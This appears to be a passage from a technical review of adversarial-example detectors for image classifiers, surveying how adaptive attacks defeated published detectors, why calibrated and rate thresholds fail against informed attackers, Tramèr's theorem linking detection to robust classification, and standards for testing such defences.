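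The method's main advantage is that it needs no adversarial examples for training. On MNIST, a competing detector trained on PGD images caught all new PGD images but none of the Carlini–Wagner images. The information terms also helped on MNIST, where adding the whole-image term to a plain autoencoder raised the detector's accuracy against Carlini–Wagner from 91.6% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-10, all the added terms together raised its accuracy against PGD by less than two points.

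In most of the tests, the attacker knew the protected classifier but not the detector. In one test, Gao and colleagues attacked both classifiers together and found that the detector still worked. But this attack only pushed the combined prediction away from the true class. It did not try to make both classifiers predict the same wrong class, which an attacker has to do to avoid detection. The small classifier also remained accurate, which is suspicious for a network with no adversarial training. The attack may have changed mainly the protected classifier's predictions.

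### The study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner had already shown in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) how much a detector's performance depends on what the attacker knows. They tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew it completely, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but not its parameters.

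Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against the unaware attacker, because the original tests had used weak attacks. The fully informed attacker defeated all ten. Five made successful attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and the other two helped only on simple data.

The table shows four of the detectors. Sizes are average l2 lengths of the changes needed for a successful attack.

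| Detector and data | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knew the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | Caught 98.5% | Every attack succeeded; size rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | Caught 81%, with 28% false positives | Defeated; size rose from 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Similarity to training images of the predicted class, MNIST | Caught the attacks | Defeated; size rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
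| Variation between random versions of the network, CIFAR-10 | Caught 95% | Defeated; size rose about fivefold, to 1.1 |

Random variation was the most effective defence, and Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one they did not completely break. Even so, they evaded it on CIFAR-10 with changes to the photographs that people could not see. Their first attack that used knowledge of this detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They succeeded after choosing a better objective, so a designer who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector was robust.

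Another detector looked for unusual patterns in the directions where images vary least. It reliably detected attacks on MNIST because the border pixels of normal digits are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such border, this difference between normal and adversarial images disappeared.

MagNet's designers claimed protection only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the parameters of the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested that claim by training their own copies of the defence. Images that fooled the copies also fooled the real MagNet in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average size of the change rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner published this attack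 before Hsu and colleagues strengthened MagNet with their detector, and nobody appears to have tested whether the detector would have stopped it.

### Why a calibrated threshold doesn't cover an attacker

The guarantee for a threshold set on held-out images assumes that new images come from the same source. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing images for their scores, so the guarantee does not limit how many attacked images score below the threshold.

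*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four standard detection scores on three sets of photographs, each time against an attacker who knew which score the detector used. At a false positive rate of 5%, the scores caught at most 2.4% of the attacks. The classifier's highest class probability had AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.09, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because attacked images usually scored as more normal than the normal images did.

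Keeping the threshold secret gives little protection, because an attacked image with the median score of normal images passes every threshold that flags fewer than half of normal images. Carlini and Wagner didn't know MagNet's real thresholds when they attacked it, so they set stricter ones on their own copies of MagNet, flagging 1% of normal images where the real defender flagged 0.1%.

### The limit of a rate threshold

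No published test seems to include an attacker who deliberately keeps an image's rate below the detector's threshold. The attack in Fischer's test did not account for the rate, but an attacker who knows the detector could easily do so, because the rate is a smooth function that training already minimises.

There is also reason to expect such an attack to succeed, because a usable threshold has to let through normal images of every class. An altered 3 whose code resembles that of a typical 8 has the rate of a typical 8, so it passes too. In the earlier example, with classes centred at 5 and −5 and an equal mixture as the reference, an image at either centre has a rate of 0.69 nats. If an attacker moves an image's code from 5 to −5, the rate is still 0.69 nats, but the classifier assigns the image to the wrong class. A two-sided threshold doesn't help, because the rate is neither high nor low.

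The same problem affects any score computed only from the code, because two images with identical code distributions get identical scores. Attackers can come close to such a match in ordinary networks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that altered images get past many detectors when their internal features match those of a natural image from another class.

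The detector is safe only if small changes to the image can't move its code that far. But an encoder that limited the code's movement this way would already make the classifier robust. Without that limit, an attacker can fool both the classifier and the detector. Compression alone doesn't impose the limit, as the earlier example of two one-bit codes showed.

### Does a score for the predicted class help?

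One improvement is to compare the code with the reference for the predicted class instead of the reference for all images, which can expose a mismatch between the code and the prediction. CEB already learns a reference for each class. In the two-class example, if the code is at −5 but the classifier predicts the class centred at 5, the ordinary rate is 0.69 nats and the class-specific score is 50 nats.

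The class-specific score doesn't detect an input whose code has moved completely to the wrong class. If both the code and the prediction belong to the class at −5, the score is zero. Scoring against the true class would give 50 nats, but a detector that knew the true class could correct the prediction.

If the general reference is an equal mixture of ten class references, it gives every code at least a tenth of the density that the predicted class's reference gives it. The rate is therefore at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, above the class-specific score, so an image that looks very typical of the predicted class will also have a low rate.

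Carlini and Wagner directly tested this kind of score, which measures how similar an input is to training images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. 80% of the attacked photographs looked more typical of the wrong class than the originals did of the right one.

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) studied invertible networks that learn a probability distribution over images for each class. These networks assign an image to the class that makes it most likely and flag it if its overall likelihood is too low. In invertible networks, the negative log-likelihood plays much the same role as the rate, so this study is probably the closest existing test of a rate detector.

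They first prove that even an almost perfect model can miss attacks. The following numbers illustrate their construction:

- Inputs have 784 dimensions, and the two classes are equally common.
- Nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell, between 1 and 1.1 units from the centre. One input in 100,000 lies inside the shell.
- Nearly all of class B lies further out, between 2 and 3 units from the centre. One input in ten billion lies inside the shell.
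- The model describes class B exactly but spreads class A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1.

The KL divergence between the model and the data is below 0.001 nats in both directions. But in 784 dimensions, the ball of radius 1 has less than 10⁻³² of the volume of the ball of radius 1.1. The model therefore gives class A almost no probability inside the smaller ball and confidently assigns points there to class B, although class A is 100,000 times more common in that region. An attacker can move almost any input from class A inwards by 0.1 or less, and the model will misclassify it while assigning it a higher likelihood than before. The attack works on about half of all inputs.

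The construction shows that a class-specific model can fit the data well and still miss attacks. Because the construction is artificial, it doesn't prove that real detectors fail.

Fetaya and colleagues also found that giving real models the wrong label barely changes the likelihood they assign to an image. With ten classes, the right class gets a probability of 99.999% if its log-likelihood is about 14 nats higher than that of each other class. The log-likelihoods of whole images run into the thousands and vary by far more than 14 nats, so an image paired with the wrong class doesn't have an unusual likelihood. Compressed codes have much lower rates, so a 14-nat gap might be noticeable there, but only if the attacker hasn't moved the code.

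The table shows the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector in their more accurate model. The l2 limit was 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10. The boundary attack uses only the model's decisions and no gradients.

| Attack | MNIST, detector ignored | MNIST, detector targeted | CIFAR-10, detector ignored | CIFAR-10, detector targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 14% | 0% | 3% |
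| Boundary attack | 36% | 0% | 72% | 100% |

The detector failed completely on CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues found that their model rated blends of two photographs from different classes as more likely than real photographs, and they suggest that this let the attack pass between classes without a drop in likelihood. Blends of two digits, by contrast, were much less likely than real digits.

Their results don't support their view that the MNIST model is robust. An informed attacker can always use the attack that ignores the detector, so at least 36% of attacks can succeed. The 0% for the modified boundary attack shows only that this attack worked badly. The CIFAR-10 results also show the risk of relying on one attack, because the Carlini–Wagner results alone would have suggested that the detector stopped 97% of attacks.

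### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a classifier and detector that are together robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that needs no detector and is robust to changes of size ε/2. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to classification than one might expect, given that a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

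"Robust with detection" means that the system accepts and correctly classifies the original image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of it. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for an image it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 will succeed, because the original image is within range and the system accepts it. Any other accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system must label it correctly, and the new classifier is therefore right in every case.

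For example, let ε be 2 and place the original image at 0 on a line. The system correctly classifies everything up to 0.5 away and rejects everything between 0.5 and 2 away. An attacker moves the image to 0.9, and the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from −0.1 to 1.9. In that range, the system accepts only the points between −0.1 and 0.5, and it classifies them all correctly.

The search is far too slow for real images, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defence. It is mainly useful for checking whether claims about detectors are plausible. In 2019, Miller and colleagues reported detector results equivalent to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for l2 changes up to 2.9. If these results were correct, the theorem would imply that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy for changes up to 1.45, but the best known classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 30%. The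 results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any known at the time.

One of these claims could not be true, because it covered changes to MNIST digits with an l2 length of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that limit could often replace the image with one of a different digit.

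The theorem does not rule out that these detectors work and that slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them.

By the theorem's converse, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different label. Better classifiers therefore raise the level at which a detection claim becomes implausible. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at an l∞ limit of 8/255, which implies a slow detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255.

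Fischer's results for the rate can't be checked this way, because the Carlini–Wagner attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change.

### Standards for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers test detectors against the strongest known attacks and against an attacker who knows the detector, use harder data than MNIST, and release their code. They also ask for true and false positive rates, preferably including the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Overall accuracy alone does not show whether a detector flags a large share of normal images.

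Designers then began testing their defences against informed attackers, but the tests were often too weak. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, although the designers of nearly all had run such tests. Many designers had reused an attack built for a different defence. Others had used an attack whose objective didn't correspond to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers and used only existing techniques. No single attack worked on all 13 defences, so they conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated.

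A fair test of a rate detector would therefore need photographs, an attack designed for that detector, and a fixed limit on how much the attack can change each image. It would also need to average over the encoder's noise and include an attack that doesn't use gradients. It should report the share of images that are both misclassified and below the detector's threshold.

Detector studies now commonly include an attacker who knows about the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *USAD* (2026) attack the classifier and detector together. In *GeoDetect* (2026), the attacker knows the score and the calibration rule but not the normal images the detector uses for comparison. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that its detector alone gave a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% under such an attack, at a false positive rate of 5%.

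Vashagh and Razavi-Far had more success with a second network, the verifier, trained on attacks aimed at both itself and the classifier. The verifier flags an image if it gives a low probability to the class the classifier predicts. Each class has its own threshold, the 95th percentile of scores on held-out normal images. Under l∞ attacks of 8/255 that targeted the verifier, between 51% and 57% of attacked images passed, compared with 97% to 100% for the four standard scores. Under l2 attacks, about 95% passed on two of the three data sets.

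The verifier's CIFAR-10 result is plausible by Tramèr's check. Allowing for missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary errors, the system's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at least about 30%. This implies that a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, which is well below the 79% or so that adversarially trained classifiers had already reached at 4/255 by 2021.

Adversarial training accounts for almost all of the verifier's success. Without it, 99.8% of the attacks passed. Mutual information was used to choose which of the classifier's internal activations best separated normal images from attacked ones. The training attacks then had to imitate the normal pattern of those activations. Removing this step reduced the share of attacks that passed on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, but also made the verifier less accurate on normal images.

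### Raising the attacker's costs

A detector can be useful without stopping every attack. Tramèr's theorem allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. The best provable defences in the paper fit this pattern, with guaranteed accuracies of 39% at 4/255 for a classifier and 37% at 8/255 for a detector. Whether the extra size matters depends on the images. Defeating the similarity detector on MNIST required changes large enough for people to start noticing, but on CIFAR-10 a fivefold increase was still invisible.

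Detectors are more likely to work when the attacker can't inspect the model and has to learn about it by sending many similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for such sequences. Two standard query attacks never succeeded against it. An attack designed to evade this type of detector succeeded, but only by adding substantial visible noise. Such a detector doesn't protect against an attacker who builds a copy of the model and sends only the finished image, as in the attack on MagNet.

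When inputs change by accident, as with a broken camera or a new kind of defect, nobody is choosing them to keep the score low. The earlier detection results on noise and unfamiliar objects are much more relevant in these cases, and a rate threshold is a reasonable tool if the codes and reference distribution suit the data. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence against deliberate attacks combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability to large models.
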